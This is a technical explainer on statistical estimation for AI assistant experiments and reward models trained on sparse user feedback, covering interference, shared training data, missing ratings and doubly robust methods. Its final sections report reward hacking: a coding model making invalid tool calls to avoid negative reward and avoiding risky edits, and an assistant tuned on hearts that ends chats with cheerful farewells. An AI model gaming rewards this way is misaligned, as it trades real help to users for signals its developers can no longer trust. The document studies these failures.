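The analyst can safely leave the prompts out only if they don't affect who responds. Suppose users with good prompts respond at 6% and the others at 2%. Satisfaction among those who respond is then 70% with the old model and 74.5% with the update, a difference of 4.5 points instead of the true 6. The analyst can correct this by adjusting for prompts separately in each arm, as with the conversation logs discussed earlier. This recovers the true rates of 62% for the old model and 68% for the update, as long as satisfaction does not affect who responds among users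 with similar prompts.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

Liu, Hudgens and colleagues (2018), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Observational Studies with Partial Interference*, define several effects for groups whose members may have different treatments. Let $\mu(a,\alpha)$ be average satisfaction among users with version $a$ when each of their colleagues has the update with probability $\alpha$. Then

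$$\text{direct}=\mu(1,\alpha)-\mu(0,\alpha),\qquad \text{spillover}=\mu(0,\alpha)-\mu(0,0),$$

$$\text{total}=\mu(1,\alpha)-\mu(0,0)=\text{direct}+\text{spillover}.$$

The direct effect is what a user gains from their own update while their colleagues' versions stay the same. The spillover effect is what a user of the old model gains because colleagues have the update. Liu, Hudgens et al. also call this the indirect effect, and let the comparison start from any share of treated colleagues, not just zero. The company's target $\tau$ is the total effect at $\alpha=1$.

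For example, suppose a user gains 4 points from having the update and up to 6 more from colleagues who have it.

| Chance that each colleague has the update | Satisfied, old model | Satisfied, update | Direct | Spillover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 64% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | 63% | 67% | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 100% | 66% | 70% | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If a company gives the update to a random half of the users in every workspace, it compares 67% with 63% and finds a gain of 4 points. If it randomizes whole workspaces instead, it compares 70% with 60% and finds the full gain of 10 points.

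The direct effect can also shrink as more people receive the treatment. Liu, Hudgens and colleagues reanalyzed a cholera vaccine trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, using 14,589 people in 425 groups. They estimated that at 30% coverage, vaccinated people had 3.4 fewer cases per 1,000 person-years than unvaccinated people in the same group, and at 60% coverage only 0.6 fewer. Raising coverage from 40% to 60% also prevented an estimated 2.5 cases per 1,000 person-years among the unvaccinated, so the smaller difference does not necessarily mean the vaccine had become less useful. The intervals were wide, and both direct estimates were compatible with zero, but the pattern is what one would expect when vaccinated people protect their neighbors.

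### When both arms learn from the same data

Randomizing workspaces does not help when the arms share something outside any workspace. Suppose that a full rollout would raise satisfaction from 60% to 70%, with 4 of the 10 points coming from the updated model itself and 6 from retraining it on the better conversations it produces. During the experiment, the company retrains both models on conversations from all workspaces, so the old model gains the 6 points as well.

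| | Old model | Update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every workspace has the same version | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Experiment with shared training data | 66% | 70% | 4 points |

The company measures a gain of 4 points. It would get the same figure if every user gave a rating, and a larger experiment would only narrow the interval around 4. No user in the experiment has a version of the old model trained only on its own conversations, so the missing 60% doesn't appear in anyone's ratings. A rise in the control arm's satisfaction from 60% before the experiment to 66% during it would be a warning sign, although satisfaction can also change for other reasons.

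Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call this error symbiosis bias. In their framework, a user's outcome depends on both the algorithm and the data that trained it. Write $d_1$ for the data that would exist if everyone had the new algorithm, $d_0$ for the data if nobody did, and $d$ for the mixed data in the experiment. The company wants the first of these quantities and measures the second:

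$$E[Y(1,d_1)]-E[Y(0,d_0)],\qquad E[Y(1,d)]-E[Y(0,d)].$$

Both terms can be wrong. If the updated model also learned less from the mixed data than it would have from its own data, and reached only 68% in the experiment, the measured gain would fall to 2 points.

The estimate can also have the wrong sign. Suppose an update asks more clarifying questions, which annoys users and lowers satisfaction by 2 points, but training on their answers raises any model's satisfaction score by 5 points. A full rollout would raise satisfaction by 3 points. In an experiment where both arms train on the shared data, both gain the 5 points but only the update arm loses the 2, so the company measures a 2-point loss and rejects a good update.

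In recommendation systems, a treatment can leak into the control group through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that promotes recent content. People in the treatment group engage more with new items, and the resulting data also train the control algorithm. Brennan and colleagues looked for this leakage in an experiment on a recommender with millions of users, where the company had randomized whole countries and the treatment boosted recently published content. Control countries engaged more with the boosted content during the experiment if their users had previously consumed much of the same content as users in treated countries. This is consistent with leakage, but the evidence is only suggestive because such countries may differ from others in further ways.

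*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) points out that pooled data differ from the data either algorithm would have produced alone, and proposes reweighting the training data. According to Brennan and colleagues, each algorithm gives less weight to data from the other arm that it would have been unlikely to collect itself. Computing these weights requires the probability that each algorithm would make each recommendation. A language model assigns a probability to every response, but two models' probabilities for a response of a few hundred words can differ by an enormous factor, which would make the weights extreme.

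How much of this applies to AI assistants depends on what the treatment and control arms share. Recommenders often learn from new data while an experiment is running. If an assistant's weights stay fixed during a month-long experiment, its users' conversations can't retrain the control model, but they can still affect its responses through a shared memory or a common library of examples.

### Doubly robust estimation with partial interference

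When users in the same group have different versions, the analyst needs an estimator that takes account of colleagues' treatments. The version that Liu, Hudgens and colleagues build most directly on AIPW is, for group $i$,

$$\hat\mu_i(a,\alpha)=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j\left\{\bar m_{ij}(a,\alpha)+\frac{I(A_{ij}=a)\,p_\alpha(A_{i,-j})}{\hat f(A_i\mid X_i)}\big(Y_{ij}-\hat m_{ij}(A_i)\big)\right\}.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the user's own version, $A_i$ lists the versions of everyone in the group, and $A_{i,-j}$ lists those of the user's colleagues. The terms work as follows:

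- $\hat m_{ij}(A_i)$ predicts the user's outcome from the versions that everyone in the group actually has.
- $\bar m_{ij}(a,\alpha)$ predicts the outcome if the user had version $a$, averaged over the versions that colleagues might have under the policy $\alpha$.
- $\hat f(A_i\mid X_i)$ is the fitted probability of the group's actual combination of versions.
- $p_\alpha(A_{i,-j})$ is the probability of the colleagues' actual versions under the policy of interest. Groups that happen to resemble that policy therefore count more.

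The analyst averages these figures over groups, giving every group equal weight. The estimator is consistent if either the treatment model or the outcome model is correct and three other conditions hold: groups do not affect one another, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes given the group's covariates, and every combination of treatments in a group has some chance of occurring. People within a group may affect one another's outcomes in any way.

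"Doubly robust" means something different here than in the rest of this subject. The models are for treatment and outcome, and the method assumes that every outcome is known. *Estimation of network treatment effects with non-ignorable missing confounders* (Sun, Zhu and Dubin, 2024) combines partial interference with data missing not at random, but the missing data are covariates. Its method uses the outcome as a shadow variable for them, so it does not help a company whose outcomes are missing.

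Liu, Hudgens and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 30 people. When at least one model was correct, the doubly robust estimators had little bias, and about 95% of their confidence intervals contained the true value. When both models were correct, the average standard error of the estimator above was 0.053, compared with 0.21 for weighting alone. When both were wrong, the same doubly robust estimator had a bias of −0.18, and only 38% of its intervals contained the true value. Weighting alone had a similar bias of −0.15 but 75% coverage, because its intervals were wider.

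A full rollout is hard to evaluate when users are randomized individually. At $\alpha=1$, $p_\alpha(A_{i,-j})$ is zero unless every colleague has the update. If the company flips a coin for each user in workspaces of 10, all 10 users will have the update in only one workspace in 1,024. If users in those workspaces answer the survey with probability 0.02, correcting for both treatment assignment and nonresponse gives each respondent a weight of 1,024 × 50 = 51,200.

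Randomizing whole workspaces avoids this. In half the workspaces every user has the update, and in the other half no one does, so $\hat f$ is one half and the formula reduces to the ordinary AIPW estimator for complete outcomes. But because no workspace is mixed, the company can estimate only the total effect and cannot separate it into direct and spillover effects. To separate them, the company could randomize in two stages, first assigning each workspace a share of updated users, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then choosing those users at random.

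### Estimation on a single network

In some products, users don't fall into separate groups. Freelancers may share files with several clients, who share files with other freelancers, until almost everyone is connected. *Auto-Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Effects on a Network* (Liu, Zhang and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) extends AIPW to a single network of this kind.

The estimator predicts each person's outcome, then corrects the prediction using people who have a particular combination of treatments in their neighborhood, which is everyone within a chosen number of links. It weights each correction by one over the probability of that combination. It estimates the average outcome if a person and their neighborhood had that combination while everyone else kept their actual treatments.

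For a company, this is the effect of a full rollout only if more distant users don't matter. Liu, Zhang and Tchetgen Tchetgen give two assumptions that would make the two equal. Either a person's outcome depends only on treatments in their neighborhood, or, once we know the treatments, covariates and outcomes of a person's direct contacts, people farther away provide no further information about that person's outcome. The method also needs:

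- a correct map of the network
- a record of every covariate that affects both treatment and outcome
- a chance above zero for every possible assignment of treatments
- a correct model of either treatment or outcome
- dependence between people that fades with distance, in a network without too many links.

The last condition replaces the assumption of independent clusters. If distant parts of the network are almost unrelated, a large network contains enough nearly independent information for the estimate to stabilize.

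In simulations on networks of 800 people, the estimator usually did well when one of its models used only random noise. In the sparsest networks, where the true direct effect was −0.230, its bias was 0.016 when the outcome model used only noise. An earlier method that relies entirely on the outcome model had a bias of 0.187, about four-fifths the size of the effect.

Confidence intervals were less reliable in dense networks. For a spillover effect that compared a treatment policy with a world in which nobody had the treatment, 94.8% of the intervals contained the true value when the network had few links. This share fell to 80.7% with about six contacts per person and to 46.4% with about eight. The weights are again the problem, because few people in a dense network have no treated contacts. In an experiment that gave the update to a random half of users, someone with eight contacts would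 have a 1 in 512 chance that they and all their contacts kept the old model. Summarizing contacts' treatments by a count, which Liu, Zhang and Tchetgen Tchetgen suggest for large neighborhoods, does not raise this chance, because a count of zero still requires every contact to be untreated.

This matters for $\tau$, because "nobody has the update" is half of the comparison the company wants.

Missing ratings also complicate the outcome model, which uses the ratings of a person's direct contacts as predictors. With a response rate of 2%, the company would almost never have all of them. If it randomized the update, it knows the treatment probabilities, so it could use a cruder outcome model without contacts' ratings and still have a consistent estimator for complete data. It would still have to deal with the users' own missing ratings.

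If a company lets customers decide when to switch, treatment is not random. Xiao and Sun (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Under Network Interference*, propose a doubly robust method for this case that compares changes over time. It assumes that treated and untreated people with the same exposure to treated contacts would otherwise have changed by the same amount on average, given everyone's covariates and the network. For a survey, the method would also need satisfaction measured before the switch.

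### When one person's rating affects another's

The estimators for treatment interference assume complete outcomes, and most methods for missing outcomes assume that people are independent. Srinivasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in *Graphical Models of Entangled Missingness*, study both problems together. They assume independent groups of a fixed size and distinguish three ways in which people in a group can be linked:

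- **Target law dependence.** People's underlying outcomes are related. One colleague's satisfaction rubs off on another, whether or not either of them answers the survey.
- **Missingness process dependence.** Whether one person responds depends on other people's characteristics, outcomes or decisions to respond.
- **Missingness interference.** Whether one person responds changes another person's outcome itself. For example, a user may become less satisfied after reading a colleague's complaint, which would not exist if the colleague had stayed silent.

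Without missingness interference, the analyst can treat each group as one observation with many variables and apply existing results for missing data. The data determine the full joint distribution of outcomes and responses if every response pattern has some chance of occurring and two kinds of dependence are absent. The first is self-censoring, in which a person's outcome affects whether it is recorded. The second is a colluder, in which one person's outcome and whether it is recorded both affect whether someone else responds. Hidden causes of responding can create further problems.

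These conditions allow some cases that the cluster-trial result excludes. Suppose users work in pairs, and a dissatisfied colleague's complaints raise a user's probability of responding from 0.1 to 0.3. The user's own opinion has no further effect on whether they respond. Colleagues tend to agree, so dissatisfied users respond more often, and 56% of users who respond are satisfied, compared with 70% of all users.

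The company can estimate both response rates from users whose colleague answered. It can then weight each pair in which both people answered by the inverse of the probability that both would answer.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Both answer | Weight | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both satisfied | 6,000 | 60 | 100 | 6,000 |
| One satisfied | 2,000 | 60 | 33.3 | 2,000 |
| Neither satisfied | 2,000 | 180 | 11.1 | 2,000 |

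The estimated satisfaction is (2 × 6,000 + 2,000)/20,000 = 70%, which is correct, but the calculation uses only complete pairs. In a workspace of 20 people who each answer with probability 0.05, everyone will practically never respond, so the company would need stronger assumptions about how colleagues influence one another. The calculation also fails if users' own satisfaction affects whether they respond.

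Suppose that people who have answered the survey also remind their colleagues to answer it. Whether a person answers then depends on both a colleague's opinion and whether that colleague answered, a structure called a colluder. The company can no longer learn how a silent colleague's opinion affects whether others answer, because it never sees that opinion.

The estimate is easier to correct if users learn colleagues' opinions only from ratings that the app displays. The app asks each user once, so the company can record which ratings were on the screen at that moment and include them in the missingness model. The data then contain everything that passed from one user to another, so this model could correct the estimate, provided that users' own opinions don't affect whether they respond.

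With missingness interference, each person has several possible outcomes, depending on who else responds. Srinivasan and colleagues show that, without very strong assumptions, the data cannot determine how all these outcomes are related, because some can never occur together. If responses are missing at random given the recorded covariates, the data determine the outcomes under any single pattern of responses. When responding depends on outcomes, the data can still determine what would happen if everyone responded, under further restrictions that include versions of the rules against self-censoring and colluders.

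In 50,000 simulated samples of a three-person network, one person's average outcome was about −2.9 when a neighbor's outcome was recorded and 3.1 when it was not. Ordinary AIPW gave a single figure of 1.5, which matches neither.

For a company, a figure between the two may be reasonable, because after a rollout some colleagues will rate the assistant and others won't. The company should worry that an update can change how many people rate. If the app displays complaints and the update makes complaining easier, satisfaction may fall because people read more complaints, even if the answers are just as good. Keeping ratings private would prevent this effect entirely, with few drawbacks.

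### Experimental designs and independent units

Training data can pass between the arms of the experiment even when ratings are private, and adjusting for missing ratings doesn't prevent this. The company has to prevent it through the experiment's design. Designs differ in how many independent units they provide, meaning groups or periods that don't affect one another. For example, suppose a company has 20,000 users in 1,000 workspaces of 20 and can run the experiment for up to a year.

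| Design | What can still distort the result | Independent units |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize workspaces | shared data and contact between customers | 1,000 workspaces |
| Randomize groups of linked workspaces | links between the groups | perhaps 40 groups |
| Randomize workspaces, one data pool per arm | less training data for each model | 2 trained models |
| Randomize workspaces, ten data pools per arm | much less training data for each model | 20 trained models |
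| Alternate the models monthly for everyone | effects that last into the next month | 12 months at most |

Randomizing workspaces reduces precision only slightly when few people answer. If 5% of users respond, a typical respondent has about one colleague who also responds. With a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' answers, the variance is only about 5% higher than for unrelated users. The loss of precision grows if the company has to combine workspaces that exchange files or produce similar data into larger groups. With 40 groups of 500 users and the same correlation, the variance more than doubles, and 40 groups may be too few for reliable confidence intervals, as the simulations with few clusters showed.

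Brennan and colleagues propose this kind of grouping for recommenders. They cluster users with similar past behavior, so that users whose data most affect one another are likely to share an arm. Their country experiment and simulations suggest that this reduces the bias, but it works only to the extent that the clusters capture how the algorithm learns.

**Separating the data pools** stops the leakage because each model is trained only on data from users in its own arm, but it gives each model less data than it would have after a full rollout. Suppose that the update adds 4 points before retraining, and that retraining adds another 6 points with everyone's data, 4 with half of it and 1 with a twentieth, while the old model stays at 60%. With one pool per arm, the company would measure 4 + 4 = 8 points of the true 10. With ten pools per arm, it would measure 4 + 1 = 5.

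The loss can also differ between the arms, particularly if they are of unequal size. To avoid unequal sizes, Brennan and colleagues describe using two small arms of equal size and leaving the remaining users on the old algorithm, outside the analysis. For recommenders, they also consider dividing both the users and the items, so that each arm sees only its own part of the catalog. An assistant has no catalog, but a company could divide a shared library of examples in the same way.

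Every workspace in an arm depends on the same retrained model, so there are far fewer independent units than workspaces. Data from a thousand workspaces can show precisely how these two trained models differ, but they cover only one retraining of each version, and another might turn out differently. Dividing the workspaces into more pools, each with its own retrained model, would show how much the results vary, though each pool would have less data.

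A switchback design alternates the models, giving everyone the old model in some periods and the update in others. Users in different arms cannot affect one another because only one arm runs at a time. But effects can carry over from one period to the next. If the 6 points from retraining persist when the company returns to the old model, it will compare 70% with 66% and find a difference of 4 points, as it did with shared data. The company could restore an earlier copy of the model and its memory at each switch, but users would keep the habits and prompts they had acquired.

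The survey measures satisfaction after a month of use, so a year provides only six months with each version. If satisfaction varies between months by about 3 points for unrelated reasons, the 95% confidence interval for the effect extends almost 4 points either way, however many users answer. Leaving out every other month to let old effects fade would halve the number of periods. Brennan and colleagues add the practical objection that switchbacks need a large share of a product's traffic for short periods. With an assistant, a harmful update would also reach every user at once.

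If a company can postpone retraining, it is simpler to randomize workspaces and keep both models and any shared memory fixed until the experiment ends, which preserves the 1,000 independent units. In the leakage example, the company would compare 64% with 60% and again find a gain of 4 points. This time, the gain would clearly be the effect of the updated model before any retraining. The company could then use separate data pools to study what retraining adds.

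## Training reward models on feedback corrected for missingness

The company can also use ratings to train its next model. It first trains a reward model to predict whether a user will be satisfied with a response, then trains the assistant to give responses that the reward model scores highly. Missing ratings can distort these scores, and both weighting and AIPW have versions meant to correct for this.

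### From one average to a score for every response

When the company estimates average satisfaction, errors for different users can cancel. A reward model's errors cancel less easily because the model has to score every response, and training steers the assistant toward the responses with the highest scores, including those whose scores are too high.

Let $X$ now stand for a response together with the conversation before it, and let $f(X)$ be the reward model's prediction of satisfaction. A loss $\ell(Y,f(X))$ measures how far the prediction is from the user's actual satisfaction, for example by the squared difference. With complete ratings, the company would choose the $f$ with the lowest average loss. With missing ratings, it can minimize a weighted loss or a doubly robust one:

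$$L_{\text{weight}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum\frac{R\,\ell(Y,f(X))}{\hat\pi(X)},\qquad L_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum\left\{\hat e(X)+\frac{R\,\big(\ell(Y,f(X))-\hat e(X)\big)}{\hat\pi(X)}\right\}.$$

Here $\hat e(X)$ is the expected loss for a response, given the outcome model's prediction $\hat m(X)$. The doubly robust loss replaces the ratings in the AIPW formula with losses, as *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) describes. If ratings are missing at random and either model is correct, the doubly robust loss equals the complete-data loss on average.

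Weighting does not always change what a reward model learns. If ratings are missing at random and the model is flexible enough to fit every kind of response, it can learn the right scores from the ratings without weights. Weights matter when the model is not that flexible. Suppose a reward model accounts for an answer's length but not for whether the request was casual or expert, and users rate 2% of answers to casual requests and 10% of answers to expert requests.

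| | Casual requests (80%) | Expert requests (20%) | Average over ratings | Average over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with long answers | 50% | 80% | 67% | 56% |
| Satisfied with short answers | 70% | 50% | 59% | 66% |

Without weights, the model learns to prefer long answers, although short ones satisfy more users.

The doubly robust loss can be very noisy. With squared error, minimizing it is equivalent to training on adjusted labels, which are $\hat m(X)$ for an unrated response and $\hat m(X)+(Y-\hat m(X))/\hat\pi(X)$ for a rated one. If predicted satisfaction is 0.6 and the estimated probability of a rating is 0.02, a thumbs-up becomes a label of 20.6 and a thumbs-down becomes −29.4. These labels have the right average over many responses, but a large network may fit a few extreme labels instead of the average.

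Researchers working on recommendation systems have studied this problem for years. Li, Zheng and Wu (2022), in *StableDR*, show that the bias and variance of doubly robust training can grow without limit when response probabilities are extremely small, and propose a version that keeps both bounded. Kweon (2024), in *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, argues that the fitted probabilities and predicted losses are often miscalibrated, and adds a step to recalibrate both. In experiments on ranking, *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) found that overestimating small response probabilities was tolerable but underestimating them could be harmful, the same asymmetry as in AIPW. It also found that even a mediocre model of those probabilities could improve on making no correction.

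### Meta's reward model for Love Reactions

Meta's Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback does not correct for who reacts. Han and colleagues trained its reward model to predict Love Reactions (hearts), coding no reaction as zero. They used a million examples and raised the share with hearts from about 0.1% to 10%. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111 for every kind of message, so it should not change how the model ranks messages, but the raw scores no longer give the chance of a heart in the live product.

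The model predicts hearts well. Given one later message with a heart and one without, it scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also had ten versions of Meta's assistant answer the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts in live A/B tests. Meta had not directly optimized any of these versions for hearts.

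They then trained the assistant on a combination of rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts, and compared three versions on about a million live prompts each.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

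The 28% rise means that about 0.128% of messages received a heart instead of 0.1%. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user can send many.

The version with the largest weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason, with closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Farewells explain little of the increase. If messages containing "bye" remained twice as likely as average to get a heart, the additional farewells would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed throughout the responses.

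### Why predicting hearts well does not measure satisfaction

If dissatisfied users never give hearts, the probability of a heart has two factors:

$$P(\text{heart}\mid X)=P(\text{satisfied}\mid X)\times P(\text{heart}\mid\text{satisfied},X).$$

Suppose a correct answer to a tax question satisfies 90% of users, and 0.05% of those satisfied users give a heart. A warm goodbye satisfies 60%, and 0.4% of those give a heart. The tax answer then has a 0.045% chance of getting a heart, and the goodbye has a 0.24% chance. A model that predicted hearts perfectly would score the goodbye more than five times as high, although the tax answer satisfies a larger share of users.

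Both the 85% figure and the 0.95 correlation compare predicted hearts with actual hearts, so this predictor would do very well on them. Han and colleagues describe the score as mainly capturing positive tone and do not claim to optimize true satisfaction. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes penalized appropriate refusals.

The best evidence linking hearts to satisfaction comes from the same analysis that linked thumbs-downs to users leaving. Users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. But people who like the product may both give more hearts and come back more often, so a warmer assistant might not make the same people more likely to return.

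*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* finds that training directly on outcomes from ordinary use can teach a model spurious correlations, and proposes removing the effect of known confounders from the reward. Meta could adjust for conversation type this way, but it has no record of how readily each user gives hearts.

Han and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can learn to compare two answers to the same prompt from ratings of single answers in separate conversations. On a public dataset, accuracy was 3% lower than with ordinary training on pairs. However, they created the single ratings by dropping one answer from each pair at random, so the experiment doesn't show that unpaired ratings work when users choose what to rate.

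### ImplicitRM's four groups

Hearts, copies and shares are harder to correct for missingness than thumbs ratings. A thumbs-down shows that a user responded and was dissatisfied, but a user who doesn't copy an answer may or may not have liked it.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes ImplicitRM, a method for this kind of feedback. Let $T$ be 1 if a user is "active", meaning that they would click if they liked the response. The method assumes that users click exactly when they are both satisfied and active. Users therefore fall into four groups, depending on whether they are satisfied and whether they are active.

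| Group | Satisfied | Would click if satisfied | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | click |
| Negative and active | no | yes | nothing |
| Positive and passive | yes | no | nothing |
| Negative and passive | no | no | nothing |

One network predicts satisfaction, $\hat m(X)$, and another predicts whether the user is active, $\hat t(X)$. Multiplying the two predictions assumes that satisfaction and activity are unrelated for a given response. If there was no click, the probability that the user was satisfied but passive is

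$$\frac{\hat m(X)\,\big(1-\hat t(X)\big)}{1-\hat m(X)\,\hat t(X)}.$$

With $\hat m=0.6$ and $\hat t=0.5$, this is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. ImplicitRM therefore treats the unclicked response as 43% satisfactory and 57% unsatisfactory. It trains the satisfaction network on such labels and the activity network in the same way, and recalculates the groups after each step.

The click rate determines only the product of the probability that a user is satisfied and the probability that a satisfied user clicks. Suppose 30% of responses of a certain kind get a click, and the method starts by estimating these probabilities as $\hat m=0.6$ and $\hat t=0.5$. It then counts each clicked response as 1 and each unclicked one as about 0.43, which gives a new satisfaction estimate of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.6, the same as before. If it had started with $\hat m=0.75$ and $\hat t=0.4$, it would have counted unclicked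 responses as about 0.64, and the estimate would have stayed at 0.75. Both pairs of estimates fit the clicks perfectly, so the procedure would stay at whichever pair it started with.

The data do not even determine which network represents satisfaction, because the two networks have the same architecture and input, and exchanging them would fit the clicks equally well. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, which clicks alone cannot establish. The choice between equally good fits must therefore depend on the networks' starting values and the patterns they learn most easily.

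### Tests of ImplicitRM

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which every response is labelled for helpfulness (HelpSteer), overall quality (UltraFeedback) or severity of harm (PKU-SafeRLHF). They converted each label to satisfied or dissatisfied, simulated clicks for training, and compared the predictions with the true labels of responses not used in training. The table shows $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the overall average.

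| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: silence means dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Standard doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
| Best competing method on each dataset | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The doubly robust baseline also treated missing feedback as dislike, so it corrected its predictions toward labels that were often false. Its poor results therefore don't show how doubly robust training would perform on ratings that include both likes and dislikes.

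The simulation does not follow ImplicitRM's assumption that satisfaction and activity are unrelated. Satisfied users were always active at first, while dissatisfied users were active half the time. Wang, Yang and colleagues then hid clicks at random to set the share of satisfied users whose clicks remained. The mismatch is harmless here because dissatisfied users never click, active or not, so the clicks look exactly as they would if everyone were active at the same rate.

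That uniform rate is a more serious limitation. If satisfied users click at the same rate $\alpha$ on every kind of response, then

$$P(\text{click}\mid X)=\alpha\,m(X).$$

With $\alpha=0.5$, a naive model learns scores of 0.45 and 0.20 for responses that satisfy 90% and 40% of users. The scores are in the right order but on the wrong scale, which lowers $R^2$. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over naive training shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.9, as one would expect if much of the advantage came from correcting the scale. The simulation included no responses like a warm goodbye, which gets more hearts than an equally satisfying answer, so the tests don't show whether ImplicitRM can correct for such differences.

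When Wang, Yang and colleagues froze the activity network, $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 0.787 to 0.646, which they interpret as evidence that activity varies between responses. But a network frozen at the wrong constant rate would also perform worse.

They also used the reward models to train assistants. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.926 for safety on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, after training with ImplicitRM and 0.838 after naive training. A change of scale alone would not alter which response ranks highest, so the higher score suggests that ImplicitRM also improved the ranking. But the training lasted only 20 steps, and another AI model judged the responses.

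### Separating satisfaction from the tendency to click

The company needs further assumptions or data to separate the two probabilities. Some recommender research assumes that only certain factors affect clicking. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), for example, assumes that the chance of recording a user's interest in an item depends on the item but not on the user.

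A chatbot company might assume instead that how likely a satisfied user is to click the heart depends only on the user's request. Clicks would then correctly rank different responses to the same request, which is enough for the many training methods that compare several responses to one prompt. But the assumption fails if a cheerful reply gets more clicks than an equally satisfying plain one, and optimizing for clicks would then reward the cheerful tone itself.

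Another approach is to collect some reliable labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, allow each response to have its own error rates. Let $\mu(X)$ be the probability that a satisfied user's feedback appears negative, and $\nu(X)$ the probability that a dissatisfied user's feedback appears positive. If $C$ is the recorded feedback, coded 1 or 0, the corrected label is

$$\frac{C-\nu(X)}{1-\mu(X)-\nu(X)}.$$

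Suppose the company codes silence as zero, satisfied users click 2% of the time, and dissatisfied users never click. Then $\mu$ is 0.98 and $\nu$ is 0, so a click counts as 50 and silence as 0, the same as weighting by the inverse of the response probability.

Pan and colleagues point out that these error rates generally cannot be identified from the noisy feedback alone. Their method estimates the rates with a network and uses them to correct the noisy labels. It then adjusts the network until the pairs of responses and corrected labels resemble those in a small set with clean labels. They suggest getting clean labels from expert audits or repeated annotation. To measure satisfaction, the company could instead follow up with users at random, so that the clean labels represent silent users too.

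### CausalRM

Wang, Pan and colleagues, in *CausalRM*, combine a correction for mistaken feedback with weights for selective feedback. In the notation above, their approach has the form

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum\frac{R\,\tilde\ell(C,f(X))}{\hat\pi(X)},$$

where $\tilde\ell$ is a loss adjusted for errors in the feedback and $\hat\pi(X)$ is the probability that a user gives feedback on the response. They report improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, both of which test safety rather than users' satisfaction.

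Users are more likely to rate responses they feel strongly about. The weights can correct for this when some responses provoke stronger feelings than others, but not when satisfied and dissatisfied users who received the same response differ in how likely they are to rate it. In the earlier example, where 80% of users were satisfied but only half the raters were, the reward model would learn a score of 0.5, the same as the AIPW estimate, instead of 0.8.

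### How training changes who responds

Weights that are correct for the current assistant may be wrong after training, because a new policy changes both the responses and who rates them. The assistant may start giving responses that were rare in the old logs, so the company has little data on how often users rate them.

Users may also change how often they give feedback as responses become familiar. Suppose a warm goodbye satisfies 60% of users, and 0.4% of satisfied users give it a heart while warm goodbyes are rare. After training, the assistant always says goodbye warmly, and the novelty wears off. The goodbye still satisfies 60% of users, but only 0.1% of them give it a heart. If the company still gives each heart its old weight of 250, it will estimate satisfaction at 0.6 × 0.001 × 250 = 15%.

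The mix of users can change as well. In Meta's experiment, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. If people who want these conversations use the assistant more while others leave, the next reward model will learn from a different group of raters.

A model can also learn to exploit the rules that determine which of its responses receive a score. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two cases at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its coding model, Composer, on signals from users. In one, Cursor originally discarded examples where Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward.

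Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding. Attempting the task then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns nothing. Training itself makes scores missing not at random, since the likely failures disappear from the data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

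Frequent retraining helps because nearly all the data come from the current model or a very recent one, but it doesn't show what silent users think. In one A/B test, Cursor's method reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, but users who give up and leave don't send such messages either. The share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, which is more reassuring because Cursor can measure it without asking for ratings.

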